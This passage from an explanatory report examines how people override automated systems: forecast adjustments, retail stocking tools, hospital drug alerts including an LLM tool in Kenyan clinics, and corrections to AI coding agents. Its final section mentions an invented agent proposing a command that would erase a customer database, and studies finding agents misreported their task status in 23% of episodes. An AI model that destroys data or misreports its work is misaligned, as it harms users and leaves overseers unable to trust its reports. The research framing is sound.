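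The main exception is a stock shortage. Suppose the software forecasts 600 units, a planner cuts the forecast to 500, and the company stocks 500. Customers want 600, but the company sells 500 and runs out. The planner's forecast matches recorded sales exactly, although the software was right about demand. If the software then treats 500 as the true demand, its next forecast will be too low. *Censored Data Forecasting* (2024) develops a statistical correction for this bias.

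Kazemzadeh and Naderi (2026) point out in *Phorecaster 365*, a design for forecasting medicine sales, that an inventory record doesn't show how many sales were lost to a shortage. They propose that the system mark shortages without automatically estimating the lost demand. An evaluator could leave out the marked periods, but that would also remove many of the cases where planners cut a forecast or order too far, making their downward changes look better than they were.

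### One product, four possible adjustments

Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, give the example of a system that forecasts 600 units and a planner who raises the forecast to 650. Actual sales are 580. The system is wrong by 20 units and the planner by 70, so the adjustment adds 50 units of error.

To compare products with different sales volumes, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, divide this change by actual sales:

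**Change in error (%) = 100 × (|adjusted forecast − sales| − |system forecast − sales|) ÷ sales**

Here the result is 100 × (70 − 20) ÷ 580, or about +8.6%. A positive number means the adjustment did harm. This is the output effect from the earlier loan example, calculated for a single product.

The table shows what other adjustments would have done with the same system forecast and the same sales.

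| Planner's forecast | Error in units | Change in error | Type of adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 650 | 70 | +50 | Wrong direction |
| 590 | 10 | −10 | Right direction, too small |
| 570 | 10 | −10 | Right direction, slightly too large |
| 540 | 40 | +20 | Right direction, much too large |

A change reduces the error only if it is in the right direction and less than twice the system's error, which in this case means less than 40 units. A change in the wrong direction increases the error by the full size of the change.

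### Adjustments at four companies

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) is the best-known study of managers' changes to automated forecasts. An earlier version, from 2006, gives detailed figures for 66,068 forecasts of 1,536 products from a retailer and three manufacturers, which made medicines, food and cleaning products.

Planners adjusted 92% of the forecasts at the food manufacturer, just over 60% at the other two manufacturers, and less than 10% at the retailer. The overall rate was only 19% because the retailer supplied 55,740 of the forecasts.

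The next table shows the size of the errors as a percentage of actual sales, before and after the planners' changes.

| Adjustments | Number | Mean error, system | Mean error, adjusted | Median error, system | Median error, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 4,013 | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 3,392 | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer, upward | 3,049 | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
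| Retailer, downward | 2,409 | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

Downward changes reduced both the mean and the median error. The manufacturers' upward changes raised the mean error but lowered the median, because a few very bad adjustments outweighed many modest improvements in the mean. An evaluator who reported only one of these measures could conclude that the planners' upward changes either helped or hurt accuracy, depending on the measure chosen.

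Overall, the manufacturers' changes reduced the mean error by 3.6 percentage points. Fildes and Goodwin estimate that the improvement would have been over 20 points if the companies had banned upward changes, but that figure seems to be the gain on the downward changes alone. Averaged over all 7,405 changes, like the 3.6-point figure, the gain is about 9 points.

Larger changes tended to help more. When manufacturers raised a forecast, they chose the right direction 74% of the time for the larger half of their changes and 55% of the time for the smaller half. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that planners risk a large change in front of senior managers only when they have good information.

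Forbidding small changes would save planners' time but probably wouldn't make a company's forecasts more accurate. Fildes and colleagues tested such a ban on later data by cancelling the smaller half of the adjustments, and the mean error rose in three of the four groups in the table.

### Why planners made poor adjustments

Fildes and Goodwin think upward changes did worse mainly because of optimism. Planners hear about promotions from enthusiastic colleagues in sales and marketing and expect too much from these promotions. Among the manufacturers, 34% of upward changes were in the wrong direction, compared with 28% of downward ones.

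After an adjustment in the wrong direction, 33% of the manufacturers' next adjustments were also in the wrong direction. If planners had been right about a promotion but wrong about when it would take effect, few adjustments in the following month should have been in the wrong direction.

Planners also seemed to make some small changes just to show that they were doing their job. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that review meetings change more of the forecasts that come up early, before people get tired. Planners can also think of an explanation for almost any movement in a sales graph, even a random one, which makes them too confident that they can predict the next movement.

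These explanations are plausible, but the companies' records can't confirm them. Three of the four forecasting systems had a field for notes, yet planners couldn't use their notes to explain their past adjustments. Some adjustments may also have been attempts to compensate for poor software. At the retailer, repeating the previous week's sales gave a more accurate forecast than the system did.

Another reason the retailer's upward changes look so inaccurate is that its planners were often estimating how much stock to hold, not how much customers would buy. If the system forecast sales of 500 units, a planner might enter 550 so that the shops would be unlikely to run out. If sales were then exactly 500, the planner's figure would count as an error of 50 units. The probation officers who raised a person's risk level to get closer supervision caused a similar problem. A company can avoid it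 by recording expected sales and desired stock in separate fields.

Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products, and upward changes again did worse than downward ones. There was little evidence that planners made good use of relevant information the software lacked, and they seemed to respond to less useful cues instead. A talk about this research, *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2024), mentions a large error in the previous forecast as one trigger for adjustments.

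Reacting to recent sales can sometimes help, however. In an experiment in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people could change an AI agent's stock orders. They often did so just after a jump in demand, and they added value by noticing shifts and seasonal patterns that the agent had not fully accounted for.

### Randomising the power to override

A more accurate forecast doesn't necessarily increase profit. Also, if a retailer removes a product from a shop, it never finds out how many that shop would have sold. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, dealt with both problems by working with a car parts retailer in the United States.

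The retailer had a tool that flagged underperforming parts for removal from particular stores. The merchants, who decide what each store stocks, rejected more than half of its recommendations. For each product in a 12-month experiment, the retailer randomly picked about 15% of the stores involved and followed the tool there. In the other stores, it followed the merchant.

The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%, but the effect depended on the product's age. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), overrides increased profitability by more than 23% for growth-stage products, which were new to the market. They reduced it for mature and declining products, which made up the vast majority.

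The merchants probably did better with new parts because the tool had little sales history for them, while the merchants could ask their suppliers. Car dealers handle most repairs during the warranty period and buy parts directly from the manufacturers, so the manufacturers learn early which parts are failing. Merchants told the researchers that they often discussed this with the manufacturers.

The evidence is also stronger for the gain on new products than for the overall loss. In several of the study's robustness checks, the loss was significant only at the 10% level, while the gain on growth-stage products was significant at the 1% level each time.

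With only a log, the retailer would have known the sales of the parts that merchants kept, but not what it would have earned by removing them. It also would have learned little by comparing stores that kept a part with stores that dropped it, since merchants keep parts where they expect them to sell. Random selection made the two groups of stores similar, so the difference in profit measures the effect of letting merchants decide.

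A log is still useful for finding out how people override a model's recommendations. FM Magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance* describes a study that used a car-parts retailer's records for one product category. Managers overrode 48% of the model's stocking recommendations, and 38% of all decisions were overrides they probably should not have made.

Managers also seem to have given way to pressure from independent store owners, who wanted to tie up less cash. The records show that managers overrode the model about equally often for independent and company-owned stores, but 37% of their overrides for independent stores reduced the stock, compared with 7% for company stores.

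### Changing the forecast instead of the order

*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports a second experiment at a car-parts chain. Merchants could override the demand forecast, which an algorithm used as an input to decide how much stock each store should hold. Their changes increased profit by 4.92% compared with the algorithm working alone.

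Kesavan and colleagues also show how a change can improve or worsen a forecast. Let ε be the error in the algorithm's forecast and η the merchant's change. The variance of the error after the change is:

**var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η)**

The term var(η) is the noise merchants add because their changes vary. The covariance is negative if merchants tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. Their changes reduce the variance only if that benefit outweighs the added noise, so a merchant with accurate information can still make forecasts worse. In the experiment, var(η) was about 2,361 and the covariance about −2,065, so the variance fell by about 1,768.

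Kesavan and colleagues ranked the 17,476 products by the gross margin each had earned in the previous year. The top tenth accounted for about 66% of the total profit gain from merchants' changes, and the top fifth for 97%. For some low-margin products, the changes reduced profit. Yet among established products, merchants changed the forecasts of low-margin products almost as often as those of high-margin ones (79% compared with 82%).

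The results of the two experiments fit a sensible division of labour, in which merchants supply what they know about demand and the algorithm calculates how much to stock. The experiments don't prove that input overrides are better than output overrides, because the first covered only products that the tool recommended removing. In both experiments, merchants were particularly useful for new products.

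### Building past overrides into the system

The 2011 American guidance told banks that overrides that consistently improve results are often a sign that the model needs rebuilding. Developers who want to learn from overrides must decide whether the new model should predict what people will do or what will turn out to be right.

In a 2006 paper, Fildes and colleagues trained their models on actual sales. For each company, they used a regression on past data to estimate how much weight to give the system's forecast and the planner's change, with separate estimates for upward and downward changes. They then tested these weights on later data, along with a simpler rule that halves every change.

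| Mean error on later data | System | Planners | Every change halved | Fitted correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 32.3% | 42.5% | 38.1% | 32.9% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 52.6% | 29.8% | 49.3% | 28.6% |
| Retailer, upward | 30.3% | 47.7% | 38.5% | 27.4% |
| Retailer, downward | 35.2% | 23.6% | 27.8% | 18.9% |

Halving the changes reduced the damage from upward adjustments but lost much of the benefit of downward ones. The fitted correction beat the planners in every row, but for the manufacturers' upward changes it did no better on this measure than ignoring the planners. Correcting past bias also improved the forecasts in the 2025 study of 147,000 cases.

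Such a correction may stop working once planners know about it. Fildes and colleagues warn that planners might put in less effort, or exaggerate their changes to offset the correction.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, trained a model to predict how workers at warehouses of the Chinese company Alibaba would respond to an algorithm's packing instructions. The algorithm told workers which box to use for each order and how to pack it. Workers departed from the instructions for 5.8% of packages, typically by taking a larger box, and lost time by switching.

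Sun and colleagues distinguish two reasons why workers departed from the algorithm's instructions. Sometimes a worker had information that the algorithm lacked and found a better solution. At other times, the instructions were too complicated to follow exactly, or the worker didn't want to follow them. The new algorithm predicted which packages would lead workers to switch to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those packages in advance.

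Sun and colleagues tested the new algorithm for two weeks in 2018 with 757 workers and 782,360 packages, randomly assigning orders to the old or the new algorithm. For the packages it targeted, the new algorithm reduced the rate of switching to a larger box from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. The shorter packing time is better evidence of an improvement, because an algorithm can always reduce overrides by recommending what people were going to do anyway.

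Copying people's behaviour made sense in the warehouse, because workers who were going to take a larger box saved time by starting with it. A forecasting system that learned to copy planners would also copy their optimism, so it should learn from the sales that followed the planners' changes.

Some companies are now testing AI agents that adjust automated forecasts. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one from the travel company Trip.com. The agent cannot alter the original forecast, and the system logs each adjustment with the evidence for it. Once the actual figures arrive, the system compares them with the original and adjusted forecasts and stores the lessons for later use.

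In a test on ticket sales for one Chinese air route around the 2026 Spring Festival, the agent reduced the mean error over 23 days from 131% to 22%. The original forecasting model had missed the holiday slump, which left a large error to correct. The test didn't measure how much the stored lessons contributed to the improvement.

Automated adjusters can make the same mistakes as planners. *JudgeCast* (2026) presents another such adjuster and reports cases where the system moved a forecast in the wrong direction or changed one that was already close to the actual result.

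## Clinicians who dismissed computer alerts

Hospital software produces drug warnings in large numbers, and prescribers dismiss most of them. The share they dismiss is easy to count, but it doesn't measure how often the prescribers or the software were wrong. A planner who changes a sales forecast soon sees the actual sales, but a doctor who dismisses a warning may never learn whether it was right, because most risky prescriptions do no harm and a sick patient can get worse for many reasons.

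### How an alert fires

*Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides* (2018) describes a typical system in the intensive care units of an American teaching hospital. When a prescriber enters an order, the software compares it with the patient's record, including allergies, other medicines, weight and kidney function. If the order breaks a rule in a commercial drug database, a warning appears. The prescriber can change the order or dismiss the warning, and a dismissal is an output override.

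Prescribers at this hospital could override an alert without explanation or choose from up to six reasons. The reasons were that the drug was worth the risk, the warning didn't fit this patient, the patient had taken the drug safely before, the order followed a protocol, the prescriber would watch for problems, or the warning was inaccurate. Prescribers who chose a listed reason could not add a comment.

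Clinicians are right to dismiss some warnings because the patient's record is wrong. Someone had recorded one patient's severe reaction to seafood as an iodine allergy, so the software warned against amiodarone, a heart drug that contains iodine. Medication lists can also be out of date. Researchers at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston found that when doctors replaced one blood thinner with another, the software often treated the old one as still active and warned about the combination.

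An allergy warning can be wrong because the patient's allergy list is wrong. This is an input fault, as in Allegheny County, and dismissing the warning doesn't correct it. Prescribers labelled 48 allergy warnings inaccurate, and reviewers agreed that 40 of the overrides were appropriate, usually because the patient had since taken the drug safely. But staff corrected the allergy list in only one of the 48 cases, so the next prescriber could get the same warning. The hospital's previous software had let prescribers delete a wrong allergy while overriding the warning.

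### Override rates and appropriate overrides

AHRQ PSNet's *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019), on a US government patient-safety site, summarizes a study by Nanji and colleagues (2018). Over three years, prescribers at a 793-bed teaching hospital overrode nearly 340,000 warnings. They dismissed 73% of warnings about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs. About 60% of all overrides were appropriate, but the share varied widely by type of warning.

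| Reason for the warning | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| Duplicate drug | 98% |
| Patient allergy | 96.5% |
| Hospital prefers another drug | 82.5% |
| Patient's age calls for a substitute | 26.4% |
| Patient's kidney function calls for a substitute | 2.2% |

Prescribers who often override alerts may still usually be right to do so. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined drug interaction warnings in primary care and identified the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates. Reviewers judged 68% of a sample of their overrides appropriate.

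A low override rate can be equally misleading. In the Brigham study of intensive care, prescribers overrode 97% of kidney warnings but only 2% of warnings about drugs unsuitable for older patients. Of the 21 age-related overrides reviewed, 18 were inappropriate. A hospital that investigated only warnings with high override rates would have missed these errors.

Results for one type of warning don't necessarily carry over to another hospital either. AHRQ PSNet's *Renal medication related clinical decision support CDS alerts and overrides* (2021) summarises a study in which prescribers overrode every kidney warning and reviewers found nearly all the warnings inappropriate, almost the reverse of Nanji's result. The Brigham researchers suggest how this can happen. Their hospital replaced a system that tailored kidney warnings to individual patients with commercial software that did not. The total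 number of warnings rose about fivefold, and half of the kidney overrides in their study concerned minerals such as potassium, which the old system had not flagged.

These figures depend on what reviewers count as appropriate. In the "Inaccurate warning" study, a pharmacist and a research assistant separately read each patient's chart and applied criteria written in advance, and a physician settled disagreements. They judged an allergy override inappropriate if the patient really had the allergy, the reaction involved the immune system, and the patient had not since tolerated the drug or begun treatment to build up tolerance.

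The criteria for drug interactions were stricter. An override was inappropriate if the combination put the patient at any risk of the harm described, and all 15 interaction overrides were judged inappropriate on this basis. The Brigham researchers considered more of the patient's circumstances, such as earlier heart readings, and their figures imply that at least three-quarters of interaction overrides were appropriate. In both studies, most of the interactions risked disturbing the heart's rhythm. Reviewers agreed about 90% of the time in each study, which is good evidence that they applied their criteria consistently but doesn't show that the criteria were right.

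### Whether inappropriate overrides harm patients

The Brigham researchers also looked for harm after 1,636 overrides in which the patient received the drug. Reviewers who did not know how their colleagues had rated each override found 16.5 harmful events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. The odds of harm remained about six times as high for inappropriate overrides after adjustment for age, sex and severity of illness.

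The reviewers' verdicts seem to identify dangerous decisions, although the link may not be entirely causal. Of the 56 events, 52 could have had another cause, and the definition of harm included some abnormal heart readings. Patients can also come to harm when a doctor was right to accept a risk. The published rates imply that roughly three-quarters of the events followed appropriate overrides, because those were far more common.

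### Whether the recorded reasons can be trusted

Banks use the reasons for overrides to find weaknesses in a model, and a hospital could use them to find bad alert rules. The first obstacle is that reasons are often missing. In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022) found no reason recorded for 37.7% of overrides at a Saudi hospital.

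The lists of override reasons also vary. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (2020) counted 177 different reasons across 10 sites, each of which offered between 3 and 100. Some had nothing to do with drug interactions. Many described something the clinician would do later, such as order a test, but selecting the reason is not evidence that anyone did it. "Will monitor" was also the most common reason for interaction overrides in the Brigham study. The researchers suggest linking it to an order for the relevant test, which would also let an evaluator check whether the monitoring happened.

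A good reason for overriding one warning may be a weak reason for overriding another. "Patient tolerated before" is a good reason to override an allergy warning, but a dose that was safe last year can be dangerous once the kidneys fail. When 30 physicians and nurse practitioners overrode kidney warnings, reviewers accepted only 58 of the 180 overrides for which the clinicians gave this reason.

Prescribers labeled only 1% of overrides "inaccurate warning", and only 22 of 493 prescribers used the label, although it should be the most useful one for repairing the software. Reviewers agreed with 83% of the allergy overrides that carried it, 70% of those about doses and none of those about interactions. A hospital could use the label to decide which rules to inspect first, but not to count faulty warnings.

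Recorded acceptances can also be wrong, because some doctors cancel an order after a warning and then enter it again. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* therefore counts an identical prescription for the same patient within 48 hours as an override. A log of only the doctor's first response would record the warning as accepted.

### AI Consult and visits left in red

Some newer alerts come from a language model instead of fixed rules. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) examines one such tool, AI Consult, at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its authors work for OpenAI or Penda. The tool ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and much stronger models have since been released.

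Each time a clinician finishes a field such as the diagnosis or the medicines, AI Consult reads the notes so far and returns a colour, an explanation and a suggested action. Green means no concern. Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a bell that the clinician can ignore. Red means a safety-critical problem and opens a pop-up. The clinician must acknowledge the pop-up but can leave the plan unchanged.

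Penda logged the notes sent to the model, the colours it returned and the final notes. If a clinician changed the plan, the model ran again and returned a new colour. Penda counted a visit as "left in red" if the last response in any category was red. This measure is based on what clinicians did after a warning, so it doesn't need a reason code.

The left-in-red rate only approximates an override rate, because a visit can end in red whether the clinician deliberately rejected the warning, didn't read it or never saw it. One clinician complained that the tool kept flagging injections even when the notes explained that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. Such a visit would count as left in red even though the decision to inject was sound. The model receives only the notes, so rewording them might also clear a warning without any change in care. Penda showed clinicians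 how their rates compared with their colleagues', which gave them a reason to clear warnings beyond helping the patient.

The study ran from January to April 2025 and covered almost 40,000 visits. At each of 15 clinics, Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians access to the tool. For the others, it ran in shadow mode, logging the colours without showing them. At first, both groups left 35% to 40% of visits in red, so the warnings had little effect. Penda then made the tool faster and more reliable and coached clinicians to use it. The share left in red fell to 20% in the group with access and stayed at about 40% in the other.

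To measure errors, 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which group each visit came from. The table covers the main period, from March. The error rates are calculated from the published relative reductions and the number of visits needed to avoid one error.

| Type of error | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% |
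| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 13% |

The physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits left in red for treatment, 54% of those left in yellow and 34% of those left in green. For the choice of tests, the colours had no clear relation to errors.

### When a heeded warning makes the model look wrong

Outcomes are harder to interpret when people act on a correct warning. Suppose a hospital's software flags 1,000 prescriptions and correctly predicts that 20% of the patients will come to harm if nothing changes. Doctors change 800 of the prescriptions and dismiss the other 200 warnings, mostly for patients at low risk.

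| | Patients | Harmed if nothing had changed | Actually harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors changed the prescription | 800 | 190 | 16 |
| Doctors dismissed the warning | 200 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 26 (2.6%) |

The hospital can observe only the last column, in which the model seems to overstate the risk nearly eightfold. If the hospital left out the changed prescriptions, the model would still seem to overstate the risk fourfold, because the doctors dismissed the warnings that mattered least, and harm followed 5% of those. If developers retrained the model on these outcomes, it would stop issuing warnings about the prescriptions where its warnings had prevented harm.

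In these cases the file records a healthy patient, which looks like evidence against the warning. When a judge jails a defendant, by contrast, an evaluator can see that the outcome is missing.

Sometimes another test confirms the warning before any harm occurs. Njeri, a clinician who used AI Consult, told Michigan Public (2026) about a child who "would have just gone home" without it. Njeri referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment. The specialist's finding is evidence that the warning was right, whatever happens to the child later. When a clinician changes a prescription after a warning and the patient stays well, that outcome doesn't confirm that the warning was right.

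### Running the model silently

In shadow mode, nobody can act on the warnings, so the outcomes show what happens without them. If the invented hospital had hidden its 1,000 warnings, about 200 patients would have come to harm, as predicted.

A weakness of hiding alerts from clinicians is that the alerts could have helped some patients. In the AI Consult study, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing a clinician in the shadow group, where alerts were logged but not shown. The log contained several red warnings that indicated a need for closer examination, and reviewers considered the death potentially preventable. An infant in the other group also died after red warnings, which the clinician may not have seen because the display was still unreliable.

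A hospital can avoid withholding a working tool by testing it silently before launch or on old records, but these tests don't show how clinicians will respond. The hospital also has to test both the tool's alerts and the advice it gives. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) ran a language model on real British patient records. The model recognised every patient who had a medication problem, but identified all the problems and the right remedies for only 46.9% of patients.

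### Asking experts to review the warnings

Experts can judge a warning before any harm occurs, and they can find bad advice that clinicians accepted, which override logs don't record. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues had physicians review 1,469 records from an earlier version of the Kenyan tool, and the physicians found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of visits. Clinicians fully or partly adopted the harmful advice in 59% of those cases, according to *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026), although follow-up found no resulting harm to patients.

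But experts often disagree. When two physicians rated the same AI Consult visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement between the reviewers of "Inaccurate warning" overrides was 0.87 on a similar scale, probably because they had narrower questions and fixed criteria.

Reviewers who read only the notes may also reward better notes instead of better care, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, studied this problem at two clinics in Nigeria. Health workers wrote a care plan, received a language model's advice and revised the plan, and the researchers kept both versions. A physician then examined and treated the same patient before rating the two plans without being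 told which was which. The advice never affected anyone's treatment, so it couldn't prevent the harm it warned about.

For 59 selected patients, academic physicians also rated the plans from the written records. The share of plans they judged to contain errors fell by 16 percentage points after the advice. The physicians who had examined those patients found a drop of only 4 points, which could be chance. The academics may have been better at judging long-term risks, especially from high blood pressure, or the treating physicians may have known what would work for each patient.

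The same study casts doubt on how well people filter advice. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations, but they chose those that brought their plan closer to the physician's only slightly more often than chance. Yet in 95% of visits, they said the model had helped them provide better care.

### Randomising who sees the warnings

A randomised trial that measures what happens to patients doesn't rely on anyone's opinion of the notes. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial of AI Consult, which randomised 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the range of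 uncertainty included no effect.

Expert reviewers in the same trial rated diagnoses, treatment plans and notes more highly when clinicians had the tool. They also examined 1,000 red warnings and considered 92% at least mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed 195, partly followed 573 and ignored 232. The experts judged 716 of these responses unjustified, so at least 484 of the unjustified responses came from clinicians who had followed the advice at least in part, which a log recording only "accepted" or "overridden" would not have shown.

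The trial could detect only a large effect on patients, such as a halving of treatment failures. Detecting modest changes in rare events such as deaths would take more than 100,000 patients. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) explains that outcomes that are easy to trace to a tool tend to matter less to patients than outcomes such as death, which have many other causes.

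Clinicians also learn from warnings, which makes the comparison less clear. In the 2025 study, the share of visits whose first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with access. One of them thought colleagues without the tool were writing better notes too. If a hospital hid individual warnings at random, a doctor who had learned from an earlier warning might avoid repeating the mistake, and hiding the warning would seem to make no difference.

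A trial that randomises warnings has to withhold some of them, which is hard to justify when a warning could prevent a death. Withholding is easier to justify for the kinds of warning that prescribers almost always dismiss for good reason, such as the duplicate-drug warnings in Nanji's study. A large hospital produces enough of these to test whether patients are worse off without them.

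## People who correct AI agents, and the logging duties in the EU AI Act

An AI agent is a model with tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending messages. It may take dozens of steps on a single instruction, and a person can intervene at any of them, whereas a clinician responds to one alert at a time. Each correction affects every later step, so it is hard to separate the agent's work from the person's.

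The distinction between inputs and outputs is still useful for agents. A person changes an input by rewriting the instruction or supplying a missing file, and changes an output by rejecting a proposed action, editing the result or stopping the run. Some interventions change both. If a developer rejects a command and explains why, the rejection overrides an output, and the explanation becomes an input to the agent's next step.

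### One coding task marked "completed"

In an invented example, a developer asks an agent to split a website's long customer list into pages.

| What the agent did | What the developer did | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Built a list that loads more names as the user scrolls | Asked for numbered pages instead | Input |
| Built numbered pages, but could not test them without sample data | Supplied the missing file | Input |
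| Proposed a command that would erase the customer database | Rejected the command | Output |
| Delivered 200 lines of code and reported success | Deleted 40 lines, rewrote 10 and kept the rest | Output |

The company's task tracker correctly shows the task as "completed", but without the developer, the website would have the wrong kind of list and the company might have lost its customer data. Supplying the file was a data correction, not an override, but it belongs in the log because it affected the result.

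To find out what the agent would have done alone, the company can restore the project to its starting point and run the same version of the agent again on the original instruction. It can then repeat this with the final instruction and all the files. Results vary between runs, so one task is weak evidence. The company could do this for 100 tasks marked "completed" and check the results with the same tests.

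| Version tested | Tasks that pass |
|---|---|
| Original instruction and files, no help | 46 |
| Final instruction and all files, no further help | 75 |
| What the developers actually accepted | 94 |

As in the earlier loan example, the difference between the first two rows is the input effect (29 more successes), and the difference between the last two is the output effect (19 more). But the input effect isn't purely the developers' achievement, because the developer in the example may have realised the instruction was vague only after seeing the agent's first attempt.

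When a coding agent misreads what a developer wants, the instruction is often incomplete. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to search 20,574 real coding sessions for moments when developers objected to or corrected an agent's work. In 27% of the 16,118 episodes they kept, the agent had misread what the developer wanted, and in 44% of those, the developer had left something important out of the instruction. The 44% is approximate, since the model's labels for causes matched those of experts only 72% of the time.

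In 23% of the episodes, the agent had misreported the status of its own work, such as whether it had succeeded. A tracker that relies on the agent's report may therefore show a task as completed when it isn't.

### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, users must approve each action, but they can switch to automatic approval. Anthropic measured how often users let the agent run with full automatic approval and how many times per turn they interrupted it. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

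| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns interrupted by the user | About 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise. People who approve each action can refuse a bad one before it happens, so they have little need to interrupt. Once they turn on automatic approval, they have to watch the agent and stop it when something goes wrong.

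Fewer approvals don't necessarily mean less oversight. Suppose one user clicks "approve" 60 times without reading, while another lets the agent run and stops it at step 41, when it opens the wrong database. The log has 60 approvals from the first user and none from the second, but only the second user caught a mistake.

The figures are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. Automatic approval rose by about 20 percentage points and interruptions by only four, and the news site The Decoder concluded that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February was an unusually heavy user and may have worked differently from the start. Neither rate measures whether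 users stopped the agent at the right moments.

The reasons for interrupting are more informative. Claude itself classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32% of them, people supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 5% they changed the requirements. These are mostly changes to inputs. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. An evaluator who counted every interruption as a failure by the agent would blame it for lacking information that nobody had given it.

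The agent also stops to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. Of these stops, 13% were to clarify a vague request and 12% to ask for missing passwords or access. The user's answer changes the input without overriding anything, so a log of only interruptions would not include it.

Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The agent probably needed less help, but the staff may also have learned to write better instructions. Rerunning old instructions on the new version of the agent would help separate these two explanations.

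Anthropic argues that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company sells Claude Code, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Still, a count of approvals is a poor measure of oversight, because it doesn't show whether anyone read what they approved.

### How much of an agent's code people keep

Interruptions are a small part of the corrections people make to AI agents. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to public logging. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, but objected to its work in a follow-up message in 45.7%.

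A developer can also correct an agent by deleting or rewriting its code without telling it, and chat logs don't record this. Baumann and colleagues could detect these corrections because their data link each session to the code the developer finally committed (saved to the project's history). The table shows what happened to the agents' code.

| | All sessions with agent-written code | Person and agent both wrote the committed code | Agent wrote nearly all of it |
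|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 59.4% | 55.9% | 65.0% |
| Deleted by a person | 29.8% | 31.7% | 26.7% |
| Rewritten by a person | 2.7% | 3.1% | 2.1% |
| Rewritten by the agent | 8.1% | 9.3% | 6.2% |

Deleting or rewriting the code is an output override. The agent usually rewrote its own code because the user had objected and told it to try again, so the last row mostly reflects changed inputs.

People kept more of the code when the agent wrote nearly all of it. Baumann and colleagues point out that the code may have been better, or people may have checked it less. Less checking is plausible, because code from these sessions introduced about 3.2 times as many security weaknesses per line as code that people and agents wrote together. The comparison isn't conclusive, though, because developers may give different kinds of project to agents than they work on jointly.

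The developers were early adopters working on public projects, so the rates may not apply elsewhere, and they also change quickly. Tang and colleagues cite an earlier version of the study, which found that only 44% of agents' code survived.

Another common measure is the share of pull requests (proposed changes to a project) that the project's maintainers accept. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that maintainers accepted 83.8% of agents' pull requests and 91.0% of people's. But an accepted request may include a lot of human work. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 364 accepted requests from agents and found 28 in which the work was revised after feedback (a change to the input) and another 28 in which a reviewer changed the code directly (a change to the output).

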